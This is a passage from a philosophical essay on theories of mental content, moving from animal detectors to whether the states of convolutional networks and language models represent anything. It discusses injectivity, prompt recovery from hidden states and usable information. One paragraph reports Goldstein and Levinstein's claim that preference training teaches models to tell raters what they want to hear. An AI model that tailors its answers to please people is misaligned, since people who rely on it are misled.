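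The problem is worse for a theory on which a state represents whatever it correlates with most closely. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the fusiform face area, a brain region that most researchers think represents faces. Its activity probably depends more closely on activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, than on faces. The theory would then imply that the face area represents another part of the brain. Chris Eliasmith, who holds a theory of this type, tried to exclude causes linked to the state by the brain's own computations. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still allows outside causes such as photons, and wrongly excludes brain states that do represent other states of the brain or body.

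Roche and Sober tested whether any theory based only on causes and probabilities could solve both the disjunction problem and the distance problem. They considered eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. One of the eight requires the state to make its content certain, much as Dretske's definition does. The test was generous, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. Some theories solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distance problem, but none solved both. This is good evidence that a successful theory needs something besides probabilities.

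### Functions that come from learning

Most philosophers who accept that conclusion add the idea of a function. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we can say it has failed. If the detector has the function of indicating horses, it can likewise fail when a cow activates it.

Dretske argued in 1988 that learning can supply such functions, and *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner, 2022) explains the argument and its difficulties. Suppose the animal in our case is a young farm dog that a farmer rewards for bringing horses in from a field. The dog already has an internal state that tends to be active when it sees a horse. Because running out at those moments leads to rewards, the state comes to control the dog's running.

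Dretske distinguishes between what triggers a piece of behaviour and what explains why that trigger has its effect. The dog runs today because the state becomes active, and the state now triggers running because it indicated horses during training. In gaining this control over running, the state also gains the function of indicating horses, and it fails to perform that function when a cow activates it at night. On this account, the state's content helps explain why the dog behaves as it does.

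Buckner argues that Dretske cannot combine a definite content with a realistic account of error. If the state must correlate perfectly with horses during training, it can go wrong only afterwards, in conditions the dog did not meet while learning. But real animals make mistakes while they learn, and may keep improving for years. If a looser correlation is enough, the state also indicates large animals and horse-shaped outlines, each to some degree. Reward depends only on how well each of these predicts success, which may not single out one of them.

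### Functions that come from evolution

Natural selection can also supply functions. Ruth Millikan developed this view in 1984, and Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* summarises its central idea that a state means "cat" if its natural function is to indicate cats. Similarly, an insect whose larvae can survive only on a horse might lay its eggs on whatever activates an inherited detector. Some of its ancestors laid eggs on cows in the dark, and those eggs died. The detector survived because it led enough of the insects to horses. Detecting cows did not help it survive, so that is not part of its function, however often cows activate it.

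This is a strong answer to the disjunction problem. The detector could be wrong more often than right, as long as it succeeded often enough for the insects to survive. The account also suggests an answer to the distance problem, since the larvae needed a horse rather than a retinal image to live on.

However, supporters of this approach disagree about even very simple animals. A frog flicks its tongue at flies and other small, dark, moving things. Egan notes that philosophers have taken the state that controls the tongue to represent a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why this is hard to settle. Evolution may have selected the frog's eye for its ability to locate black dots, an ability that helped frogs feed because flies look like black dots. If so, a frog that snaps at a drifting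 speck of dirt has made no error.

Karen Neander accepts contents of this modest kind. Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024) describes her theory as concerning how perceptual systems work now and limiting content to what those systems can discriminate. The insect might then represent "large shape with a horse's outline". That is a reasonable thing for an insect to represent, but a cow in the dark may also have that outline, in which case the insect would not be making the error we set out to explain.

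Defining function by history also raises a more general problem. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy could recognise a horse as well as the original could, but neither evolution nor learning has given its states a function, so on these views they have no content. Heemskerk reports Millikan's reply that there is no good explanation of why the copy behaves as it does. That reply is fair if content is supposed to explain why a mechanism exists, but less convincing if content is supposed to explain how the mechanism works, because it works the same way in both bodies.

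### Task functions

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a theory that covers both learning and evolution. He sets aside beliefs and conscious states to focus on simpler kinds of representation, so a horse detector is the sort of case his theory should fit. The theory relies on what he calls task functions. As Heemskerk explains, a system has a task function when it robustly produces an outcome that a process such as learning or natural selection has stabilised. Bringing in horses is such an outcome for the farm dog, because the farmer's rewards have made it a habit.

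On Shea's view, the state's content is the condition that most directly explains how the system came to produce that outcome. The dog succeeded because its state correlated with horses, so the state represents horses. The retinal image is a less direct explanation, because it explains the dog's success only if we add that such images usually come from horses. Cows in the dark do not help explain the dog's success, so the state is wrong when one activates it.

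The correlation does not have to be strong. A state that correlates only loosely with predators can still represent them if fleeing when it is active has kept an animal alive. Shea's answer to the distance problem is therefore better than any based on the closest correlation. Its weakness is that it needs a single most direct explanation, and there may be several. The dog succeeded by running towards horses, but also by running towards the animals the farmer wanted in. Shea's theory needs a reason to prefer one of these descriptions.

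### Content as what error correction moves towards

On Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on how future learning would change it, rather than on its past. When the farm dog runs towards the dark shape, it expects a whinny and the smell of a horse from earlier experience, but it hears a moo. The mismatch leads the dog's brain to adjust, perhaps by giving more weight to sound and smell at night, and after enough nights like this the state responds less often to cows. The state's content is whatever property this kind of learning makes it systematically likely to indicate better, in the dog's actual environment, if the state changes at all. The state's cell currently includes cows in the dark, but the state means "horse" because learning is removing those cows from the cell.

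This may seem circular, because it defines content by the correction of errors, and an error seems to be a failure to match the content. Buckner replies that the animal only has to compare what it predicted with what it senses next, not its state with the true content. Someone fooled by a plastic duck expects quacking and feathers, and their absence signals an error even if nobody says the duck is a decoy. Buckner also does not rely on learning in which an outside supervisor supplies the right answers, because those answers would presuppose the content that the theory is supposed to explain.

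Buckner illustrates the theory with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The model is a neural network that predicts its own next inputs through a narrow middle layer. When a prediction fails, training makes the middle layer distinguish more sharply between inputs that lead to different outcomes. Because the layer is too small to record everything, training also makes it respond more similarly to inputs that lead to the same outcome. In filter terms, training repeatedly adjusts the network's cells to reflect the differences that matter for prediction.

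Buckner hopes the theory will help with real disputes. In an experiment that Hare, Call, Tomasello and Agnetta published in 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees tended to take food that a dominant chimpanzee could not see. Some researchers conclude that the low-ranking chimpanzees represent what the dominant one sees. Others say they represent only its line of gaze, which runs from its eyes to the nearest solid object. Dozens of further experiments did not settle the matter. If Buckner is right, researchers should study how the chimpanzees change their responses when their expectations fail, since those changes should differ depending on which of the two they represent.

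The theory applies only where an animal can learn and has evidence of its errors to learn from. If the cows in the dark were silent and always wandered off before the dog arrived, the dog would have no reason to revise its state to track only horses, and "horse or cow in the dark" might be the right content after all. An insect that cannot learn has no content of this kind, though Buckner allows that it may have a simpler kind that comes from evolution.

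### Carrying information and classifying

Each of these views can explain why a state represents one thing and not another. A further question is why it represents anything at all. A system can be wrong only if it classifies things. A shadow carries information about the object that casts it, but as Matthen points out, we do not say that the shadow has made an error when a curved surface gives an object that is not round a round shadow.

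Matthen compares the senses to a telephone company's billing system. The signal from a call carries the caller's voice, signs of the condition of the line, and a code that identifies the customer. The billing system extracts the code and ignores the rest, because its job is to record what each customer owes. A telephone extracts the voice from a similar signal. Both receive much the same information, but each sorts it into categories that suit its purpose.

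Speech provides a real example. The "b" sounds in "bat" and "bottom" may have different acoustic patterns, with no opening stretch in common, but the speaker's mouth produces them in the same way. A bird in the room receives the same sound waves, and so the same information, but it does not hear a "b". The cell looks like a miscellaneous collection if we define it over sound waves, but it is a natural group if we define it over mouth movements. The purpose of understanding speech gives us a reason to prefer mouth movements, a reason the filter account could not provide by itself.

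Artiga and Sebastián make a similar complaint about all purely informational theories. Anything with causes carries some information about them, so if carrying information were enough for representation, representations would be everywhere. They argue that a theory needs functions, or something like them, to distinguish a brain state from a shadow.

### Replacing certainty with comparison

Some philosophers have tried to allow for error without adding functions. They drop Dretske's demand for certainty and compare probabilities instead. According to Marius Usher's theory from 2001, as Artiga and Sebastián state it, a state R represents S when two conditions hold:

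P(R | S) > P(R | any other candidate)

P(S | R) > P(S | any other state of the system)

In other words, S is better than anything else at activating R, and R is a better sign of S than any other state is. Our original detector was active for every horse but only a fifth of the cows. If "horse" and "cow" are the only candidates, and no other state is a better sign of horses, the detector represents horses and its response to the cow in the dark is an error. This improves on the bare filter account.

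The result depends on the list of candidates, though. If the detector responds to 95% of horses in daylight but only 60% of horses in the dark, "horse in daylight" does better than "horse" on Usher's first condition, and responding to a horse at night counts as an error. Robert Rupert's version of the theory avoids this by considering only natural kinds, which do not include horses in daylight. But Artiga and Sebastián point out that this restriction does not exclude causes such as photons, if those are natural kinds too.

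They also argue that these theories cannot explain errors that happen most of the time. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, which protects them from predators. Suppose that 60% of bee-like insects are droneflies and 40% are bees, and that a predator's "bee" state responds to 60% of each. When the state is active, the insect is a dronefly six times out of ten. Yet the predator stays away, which would make little sense if the state meant "harmless food" rather than "bee". On Usher's theory the state cannot mean "bee", because bees are no more likely than droneflies to activate it.

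One could reply that the state means "bee-looking thing", which both insects are. That may be right for a simple predator, but people can think about bees, and some of them may mistake droneflies for bees most of the time. It also seems wrong that content should depend so heavily on how common things are. Artiga and Sebastián remark that if it did, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents.

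Comparing probabilities also creates problems that the filter account avoids. If one of two metamers is slightly better at activating a colour state, Usher's theory makes that metamer the state's only content, and seeing the other one becomes a mistake. The theory also prevents two states from representing the same thing, since only one of them can be the best sign of it. But we may both see and hear where a ball is going, and the brain seems to benefit from having the same information twice. On the filter account, a green output covers both metamers, and two outputs can have the same content.

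Rupert suggested that a state has a disjunctive content when two causes are about equally good at activating it. This would handle metamers but would also make the predator's state mean "bee or dronefly". A theory has to include both metamers in the content of one state and exclude droneflies from the content of the other, even though the probabilities may be the same in both cases.

### Maximal mutual information

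Other defenders of information theory think that philosophers have used too little of it. Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, objects that they usually ask only how much information a signal carries about some condition in the world, when the theory also covers how systems process and transform information. Pohl et al. (2026) present information theory as a conceptual tool and use it to state more exactly what neuroscientists already look for when they study representations. Such work can make claims about content more precise, but it does not show that information alone makes those claims true.

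Heemskerk does say what makes them true in a 2024 proposal. A state represents whichever item, from a set of candidates, shares the most mutual information with it. He adds three conditions: later parts of the system must be able to use the differences between the state's values, the senses must be able to detect the differences between the item's values, and the function of the system that contains the state must determine the set of candidates. Heemskerk argues that neuroscientists already rely on this theory without stating it. For example, they may show a cell many random images and average the ones that make it fire. Under certain statistical assumptions, this finds the feature that shares the most information with the cell's activity.

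We can test the proposal on the 50 horses and 50 cows. As with dogs and fur, the detector's state shares 0.61 bits with whether there is a horse and 0.97 bits with whether there is a horse or a cow in the dark. If both are candidates, the disjunction is selected because it shares more information with the detector's state, and the detector is never wrong. The system's function makes error possible by removing the disjunction from the list, so that "horse" can be selected and mistaking a cow in the dark for a horse is an error.

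Heemskerk uses Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, whatever its history. This gives the swamp copy the same contents as the original. But it may also seem to make failure impossible, since a stopped heart contributes nothing to pumping blood and so would have no function to fail at. Heemskerk answers that the function belongs to hearts as a type. Even if every heart on Earth stopped, a visiting scientist could discover what hearts do by applying electricity to one and watching the blood move.

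This works well for damaged parts, and neuroscience needs an account like this. In one study that Heemskerk describes, a patient with brain damage saw one side of every face as distorted. When the researchers turned a face upside down, the distortion moved with it. They inferred that healthy brains also code faces relative to the face itself. That inference depends on treating the patient's condition as a failure of normal processing.

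The horse detector is different, because nothing in it is damaged. Every healthy detector of its type responds to cows in the dark. That response counts as an error only if we describe the detector's capacity as recognising horses rather than responding to horse-like shapes. Heemskerk argues that such descriptions pick out real phenomena and do not depend on what a scientist has in mind. But both descriptions are true of this detector, and a function without a history gives us less basis for choosing between them than we had with Millikan's insects.

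Shea rejects mutual information for a different reason. It may pick out something close to the senses when something more distant explains why a habit survived. Heemskerk accepts that Shea's theory is meant to explain why a system has a representation, while Heemskerk's own is meant to explain how the system performs a task.

### Content as a gloss

If the right content depends on the question, there may be no single right content, which is roughly Egan's view. She accepts that brains contain real vehicles, but holds that scientists assign contents to them partly for convenience. In her view, a complete scientific explanation would state the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the processes that compute it, and the conditions in the world that its states normally vary with. Saying that a state represents a horse adds what she calls an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics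 with the ability we wanted to understand.

On this view, the answer to the dispute about the frog depends on what we want to explain. If we are interested in the frog's place in its environment, we should say that it represents flies. If we are studying its visual system, "small dark moving thing" may be better. Similarly, a farmer could say that the dog mistook a cow for a horse, and a vision scientist could say that it correctly detected an outline. Egan still requires that the state vary with the condition we name, and that we be able to show how the system uses it. But several contents will usually meet these requirements, and we then choose between them according to our purposes.

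Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies with a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao. They described faces with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture, and recorded from face-sensitive cells in macaque monkeys. Each cell in effect multiplied the numbers by its own weights and added the results, much as a unit in InceptionV1 does. But some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both types computed the same kind of function, so Heemskerk concludes that the researchers distinguished them by content, and that content was therefore part of the explanation.

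Egan can easily reply that her complete explanation already includes what each state varies with. She can say that one type of cell varies with shape and the other with appearance, without calling shape or appearance content. Heemskerk also argues that brain states vary with many things that the rest of the brain cannot use. If we count only what later brain areas can decode, we get a much narrower set of contents, limited by the brain's abilities instead of our interests. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao showed only what researchers could decode from the cells. The hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the same information still needs testing.

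Even if the hypothesis is correct, it may not explain the dog's error about the cow. Heemskerk says that flies may help a toad feed even though the toad can decode only little black dots. By the same reasoning, the dog's brain may be able to decode only a certain outline from its detector, and the cow has that outline in the dark. Heemskerk's reply makes content depend less on our purposes, but the content it supports is that something with that outline is present, and the dog was right about that.

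### What the filter fixes and what function selects

A filter theorist can accept that functions are necessary and still keep much of the original account. The filter and its surroundings determine which inputs fall in the same cell, and so which conditions the output can carry information about. A function then selects among those conditions. It can give us a reason to say that a state represents animals rather than retinal images, and it can make one part of a cell the target and the rest possible errors. The farm dog's state has the function of indicating horses, and we can predict from its cell that the dog will confuse horses with cows in the dark.

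The filter also limits which functions a state can acquire, because selection can only work with differences that the filter keeps. If the dog's state had been equally active for horses and cows in every light, learning could not have recruited it to tell them apart, because running when it was active would have brought no more rewards than running at random.

But this concession makes an output's content depend partly on what the output is for. The original account explained coarse content by the filter's merging of inputs, as when a red output covers both scarlet and crimson. Two species of bird might have eyes that merge scarlet and crimson in the same way. One species can eat berries of both colours, so its response to them represents red. For the other species, crimson berries are poisonous, and the response survived only because scarlet ones were more common. A bird of this second species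 makes a mistake when it eats a crimson berry, although an examination of its eyes and brain would find the same filter as in the first species.

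## Whether a trained network counts as a filter, and on what

Some trained networks merge different inputs, much as the two birds' eyes merge scarlet and crimson. Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 are the clearest case, because their designers build in some of the merging before training.

### How convolution and pooling discard position

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a kernel, along the input and calculates a total at each position. Pooling then divides the totals into groups of neighbours and keeps one number from each group, usually the largest. Suppose the input is a row of seven pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, and the kernel's weights are −1 and 1. At each position the kernel subtracts one pixel from the pixel to its right, which gives six totals. As in InceptionV1, the network replaces any negative total with zero. It then pools the first three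 totals and the last three separately.

| Row of pixels | Six totals | With negatives set to zero | Output after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | (0, 1) |
| 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 −1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | (0, 0) |

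This kernel detects edges where dark changes to light. The edge is in a different place in each of the first three rows. Convolution keeps that difference, since the 1 moves with the edge, but pooling removes it. In the fourth row the edge has moved into the other group, so the output changes. The other steps lose differences too. Setting negative totals to zero makes the light-to-dark edge in the last row indistinguishable from no edge. The subtraction removes differences in overall brightness, because lightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the totals unchanged.

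The output sorts the 128 possible rows of dark and light pixels into four cells. The outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each cover 32 rows, (1, 1) covers 56 and (0, 0) covers 8. If all rows are equally likely, the output carries 1.77 of the 7 bits needed to identify the row. On the filter account, (1, 0) represents that there is a dark-to-light edge in the first four pixels and none in the last four. For rows with a single edge, this is a coarser determinate of the edge's position, covering an unbroken range of positions.

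### Abstraction, and training as selection

In 1690 John Locke asked how anyone could form a general idea of a triangle. The idea has to cover triangles of every shape without having one particular shape, so Locke concluded that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this as an idea with inconsistent parts. Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* argues that convolutional networks show how Locke could have been right.

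Buckner treats each photograph as a point in a space where similar photographs are close together. If we compare pixels, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Each round of convolution and pooling moves the points, until cats in every pose are near one another and a simple boundary separates them from dogs. The general idea of a cat is a region of this space, which covers cats in every pose without being a picture of any of them.

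Buckner uses the engineers' term "nuisance" variation for differences such as position, size and angle. Buckner defines one format as more abstract than another if it better tolerates the nuisance variation that a network must overcome to succeed at a given range of tasks. What counts as a nuisance therefore depends on the task. The angle of a clock's hands, for example, is a nuisance when the task is to recognise clocks but is needed to tell the time.

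Training adapts the network to its task by changing the kernels. If the weights in our example were ½ and ½ instead of −1 and 1, the kernel would average neighbouring pixels, which keeps brightness and blurs edges. Training would favour −1 and 1 for a task that depends on edges, and ½ and ½ for one that depends on brightness. Training can also affect what pooling ignores. If a network pools the outputs of a kernel that detects upright edges and another that detects tilted ones, the result no longer shows which way the edge leans. Buckner quotes a textbook on how a network can in this way "learn which transformations to become invariant to". The network ignores small shifts because of how it was designed, but whether it also ignores tilt depends on training.

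*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) compares training to natural selection. Weights that reduce errors persist, just as traits that help an animal survive do, so we can say what the weights are for. Unlike random mutation, training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference is irrelevant to function. That seems right, since the farm dog's learning was not random either. A harder problem is that training adjusts all the weights together to improve one overall score, so it is difficult to say what any single unit was selected for.

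### When every input has its own activation

In Buckner's account, each photograph of a cat keeps its own point within the region for cats. This is a problem for the filter account. If a network is injective, meaning that it never gives two inputs exactly the same activations, every cell contains a single input. The filter account then implies that each state represents the precise input that produced it, and that no state represents anything coarser than another does.

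A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers that successive layers update. The last token's final list, called its final state, determines the model's prediction of the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in the standard type of language model, different prompts almost certainly lead to different final states.

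Nikolaou and colleagues' proof takes any two different prompts and asks which weights would give them the same final state. The squared distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a very smooth kind of function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing on it, as a dart has no chance of hitting a line with no width. They show that the distance isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. Since there are finitely many prompts up to any fixed length, random starting weights separate all of them with probability one. Training could undo this only by squeezing a broad range of possible weights onto the thin set, and they prove that no finite number of ordinary training steps does so.

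They also looked for exceptions by comparing the final states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a match. Their algorithm SipIt can recover a prompt from the states at all its positions. The state at each position depends only on the tokens so far, so SipIt tries candidates for the first token until one produces the right state, then moves on to the second. It recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from the small model GPT-2. They leave finding an efficient way to recover a prompt from the final state alone to future work.

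On Dretske's definition, the final state carries in digital form the information that the prompt was this exact string of tokens. The theorem does not cover InceptionV1, which sets negative totals to zero and pools. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the question open even for image models built like language models. But a layer of InceptionV1 applies many kernels, and a shift that leaves one pooled number unchanged may alter another. Whole layers of an image network might therefore distinguish nearly all photographs even though single units do not.

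A similar problem affected an earlier dispute about whether layers compress information. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that layers first gain information about the right answer, then spend most of training losing information about the input. They suggested that this loss helps networks handle new examples. To measure it, they sorted each unit's activations into a limited number of bins. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the result depended largely on the type of unit. When a unit's output levels off at both ends of its range, its activations pile up in the outermost bins, which looks like compression. Networks with units like InceptionV1's generally showed no such loss, yet could still do well on new examples. Without bins or added noise, a network that gives every input its own activation loses no information about the input.

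### Noise and rounding

A filter theorist could reply that exact activations exist only in the mathematical description of a network. Computers round numbers and physical signals are noisy, so perhaps we should treat states that are close enough as the same.

Rounding guarantees that some different prompts produce the same final state. Suppose the state consists of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, and the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The state can take at most 2^65,536 values, and there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a state. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so rounding may never give the same state to two prompts that anyone would write.

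Tests on real text support this. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested passages from a set of 100,000 texts and found no shared states at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, and a small number after rounding them to 4 bits. The paper also proves that noise cannot merge any prompts if it moves every state by less than half the smallest distance between two states. Stronger noise makes some prompts indistinguishable, starting with the closest pairs, but then we need a reason to choose a particular noise level.

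Adding noise is also a poor way to keep some differences while discarding others. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tried to hide the exact wording of users' prompts in a model's stored states while leaving the model's predictions mostly intact. None of the 1,536 noise patterns Bell tested achieved even moderate success at both. Bell did better by training a new kind of model that makes its predictions from a small, separate part of its state. A filter of this sort may be possible, but the network has to be designed to produce it.

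In one of Bell's tests, an attacker tried to identify a prompt from its noisy state in Mistral-7B by finding the closest match among stored states, and succeeded only 7% of the time. An attacker who knew the pattern of the noise, and gave less weight to the directions it disturbed most, succeeded every time. Noise was supposed to make the state's content coarser regardless of who reads it, but how well it hid the prompt depended on whether the attacker knew the noise's pattern.

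### Coarsening at the final output

Merging is easier to find in a network's final output. InceptionV1 assigns many different photographs to the same category, and a language model may write the same word after many different prompts. These answers fit the definition of a filter's output, and their cells, the sets of inputs that produce the same answer, do not depend on how well anyone can interpret activations.

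However, on this reply only the answers have coarse contents, and the dispute was about internal states such as the dog unit's. Even the answers become coarse very late. A language model's last layer gives every token a probability, and two prompts that lead to the same word may still produce slightly different probabilities. The two cases merge when a program picks one token, and the people running the model decide whether the program takes the most probable token or draws one at random.

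If we extended the coarseness backwards, by treating two internal states as the same whenever the rest of the network would give the same answer for both, every layer would have the same cells. The complete state of an early layer that detects edges and that of a late layer that detects dogs would both represent only that the input leads to a certain answer. We would lose the differences between layers that made it interesting to look inside the network.

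### Usable information

The remaining option is to accept that an activation preserves everything and count only the information that somebody could extract from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an enemy's encrypted messages. These carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot break the code.

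Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to V, a family of prediction methods available to the reader:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any method in V can achieve after seeing X, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the method gave to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. If V contains every possible method, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is ordinary mutual information.

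For example, suppose units a and b are each 0 or 1 at random, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Together, the two activations determine Y, so they share 1 bit of information with it. Now consider a reader who can only multiply activations by weights, add them up and turn the total into a probability. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so this reader's usable information is zero. If the next layer passes on a and b and adds a unit c = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both a and b are 1, then a + b − 2c equals Y, and the same reader can recover the whole bit.

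Calculation can create usable information, but no processing of a signal can increase its mutual information with something else. A network's later layers therefore cannot contain more information about dogs than the pixels did, but they can make that information easier to extract. They may do the same for details we would expect them to discard. Buckner reports a 2016 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that information about nuisance variation was most accessible in the deepest layers of networks trained to recognise objects. Those networks apparently made it easier to tell both what an object was and how it was placed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstraction mainly means leaving things out.

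Conversely, a state may carry much information about something in a form so convoluted that a simple decoder can use little of it (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026). Badger (2026) gives a likely example in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*. He trained decoders to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from a small model's final state, giving each decoder about a day on a single powerful chip. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right with a model trained to predict the next token, barely more than the 4.7% it got with an untrained model. It got 33.5% right with a model of the same design trained to reproduce its input. The theorem applies to such models whatever their training task, so the wording is probably present in both trained models' states, but the task greatly affects how easy it is to recover.

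Defining content by usable information therefore makes contents coarse again, and it fits the idea that training selects which differences to keep. But it makes content depend on the reader. A state that represents a passage's rough subject to Badger's decoder would represent the passage's exact wording to a reader with unlimited computing power. Dretske's definition already allowed for what a receiver knows, but this is a larger concession, because two readers with the same background knowledge can now find different contents in the same state.

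The network's own later layers might serve as the reader, which would fit Heemskerk's condition that later parts of the system must be able to use the information. Content would then depend on a reader, but not on us or our tools. This is the most promising repair, but it is incomplete. With their present weights, the later layers of a language model predict only tokens, so we cannot directly measure how well they predict anything else. If we let their weights change, we measure what they could learn to extract, which may be more than they use now.

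### Training photographs, new photographs and animals

We also have to decide what a network's states carry information about. For the dog unit, X could be the set of training photographs, the photographs people give the network later, or the scenes in front of the cameras.

Suppose the training photographs included no fur rugs, so the unit was active only for dogs. A furniture shop then uses the network to sort its catalogue, and the unit becomes active for fur rugs too. If X is the set of training photographs, the unit's activity guarantees that the photograph shows a dog. If X is the set of photographs in use, the unit now represents "dog or fur rug", and its content changed when the shop started using the network. Neither answer is satisfactory, because the first relies on a perfect record over past inputs, which is not enough for Dretske, and the second brings back the disjunction problem.

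It seems better to use the two sets of photographs for different purposes. The training photographs help explain why the unit has its weights, so they are relevant to its function, while the shop's photographs determine how reliably it now performs that function. The unit's responses to rugs would then be errors. Its function could still be to detect either dogs or dog-like fur, since training rewarded detecting either.

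### Text or the world behind it

The choice of X matters even more for language models, because many of them receive only text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from a thought experiment by Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters, never to the things they stand for. A language model seems to be in the same position, with lists of numbers instead of characters.

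If X is the set of prompts, the injectivity result applies, and each final state's cell contains only one prompt. If X is the set of situations in the world, each cell contains an enormous number of situations. The prompt "It is raining in Paris" fits both light and heavy rain, and someone might also have written it on a dry day. The technical objection therefore loses much of its force if a model's states are about the world. But we then need a reason to think they are about the world, because the text determines the states whatever the weather is.

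Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the people who wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because a chain of testimony connects us to someone who has handled it. A language model adds one more link to such a chain. Goldstein and Levinstein argue similarly that cats cause text about cats, which causes activations in the model. They add that a state need not be an effect of the thing it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the storm and the reading.

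These chains would not meet Dretske's definition, which requires certainty. If nine out of ten written reports of rain are true, a state that identifies such a report makes rain likely but not certain, so under his definition it carries only the information that somebody wrote those words. This may be a bigger problem for the definition than for language models, since human testimony is no more reliable.

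Emily Bender and Alexander Koller offered a well-known argument for the opposite view in 2020. In their thought experiment, a highly intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages that two people send each other. Then one of them describes a newly invented catapult. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus could not respond properly, because it has never been able to connect the words to anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus does carry information about the catapult if it can predict what each person will say about it. They think it is unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult, because we aren't told enough about its internal states. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable octopus might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about particles they can't see.

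Some models receive images as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein think this gives them a form of contact with the world that text-only models lack. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more skeptical. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict how the recordings continue. Its data would be extremely rich, but like a language model, it would only be predicting the next part of a record of other people's lives. Adding pixels to a language model is also unlikely to settle what its states are about, because the dog unit could already be read as representing pixels rather than dogs.

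Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add a function. A next-token prediction is correct if that token came next, whether or not the sentence was true. But companies often train models further by having people rank their answers. If the companies tell raters to favour truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false statement is then a misrepresentation. For models without this extra training, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt containing worked examples can set a similar, temporary standard. For instance, someone might show a model how a few colour words match measured amounts of red, green and blue light, then ask about a new word.

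Goldstein and Levinstein say, less generously, that the later training teaches models "to tell people what they want to hear". Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so their rankings support the function of saying what raters accept at least as well as the function of saying what is true. The two functions nearly coincide for facts that raters can easily check, but not where raters share a mistake. The rankings also apply to whole answers, so we cannot infer from them what any particular internal state represents.

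Goldstein and Levinstein's own suggestion is more useful for internal states. A model that tracks how physical objects behave will better predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training on text alone could select states that track the world as a means of predicting text. Experiments are needed to determine whether training has done so in a particular model.

### Causal history and users

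Cappelen and Dever look for content mainly outside the network. The designers of their imaginary system, SmartCredit, trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of this history. They adapt Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to when somebody gave that person the name. They argue that existing theories of this kind are modelled too closely on human beings, and that we need more general versions for machines.

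As with the twin dog units, two networks with identical weights could then differ in content, and here they could be about different subjects. SmartCredit's input is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, such as how many Twitter followers a customer has. Suppose an association of vets trains the same program on records of horses' diets and exercise, scored for risk of lameness, and by coincidence all the numbers match SmartCredit's. The output 550 would be a credit score in one network and a lameness score in the other.

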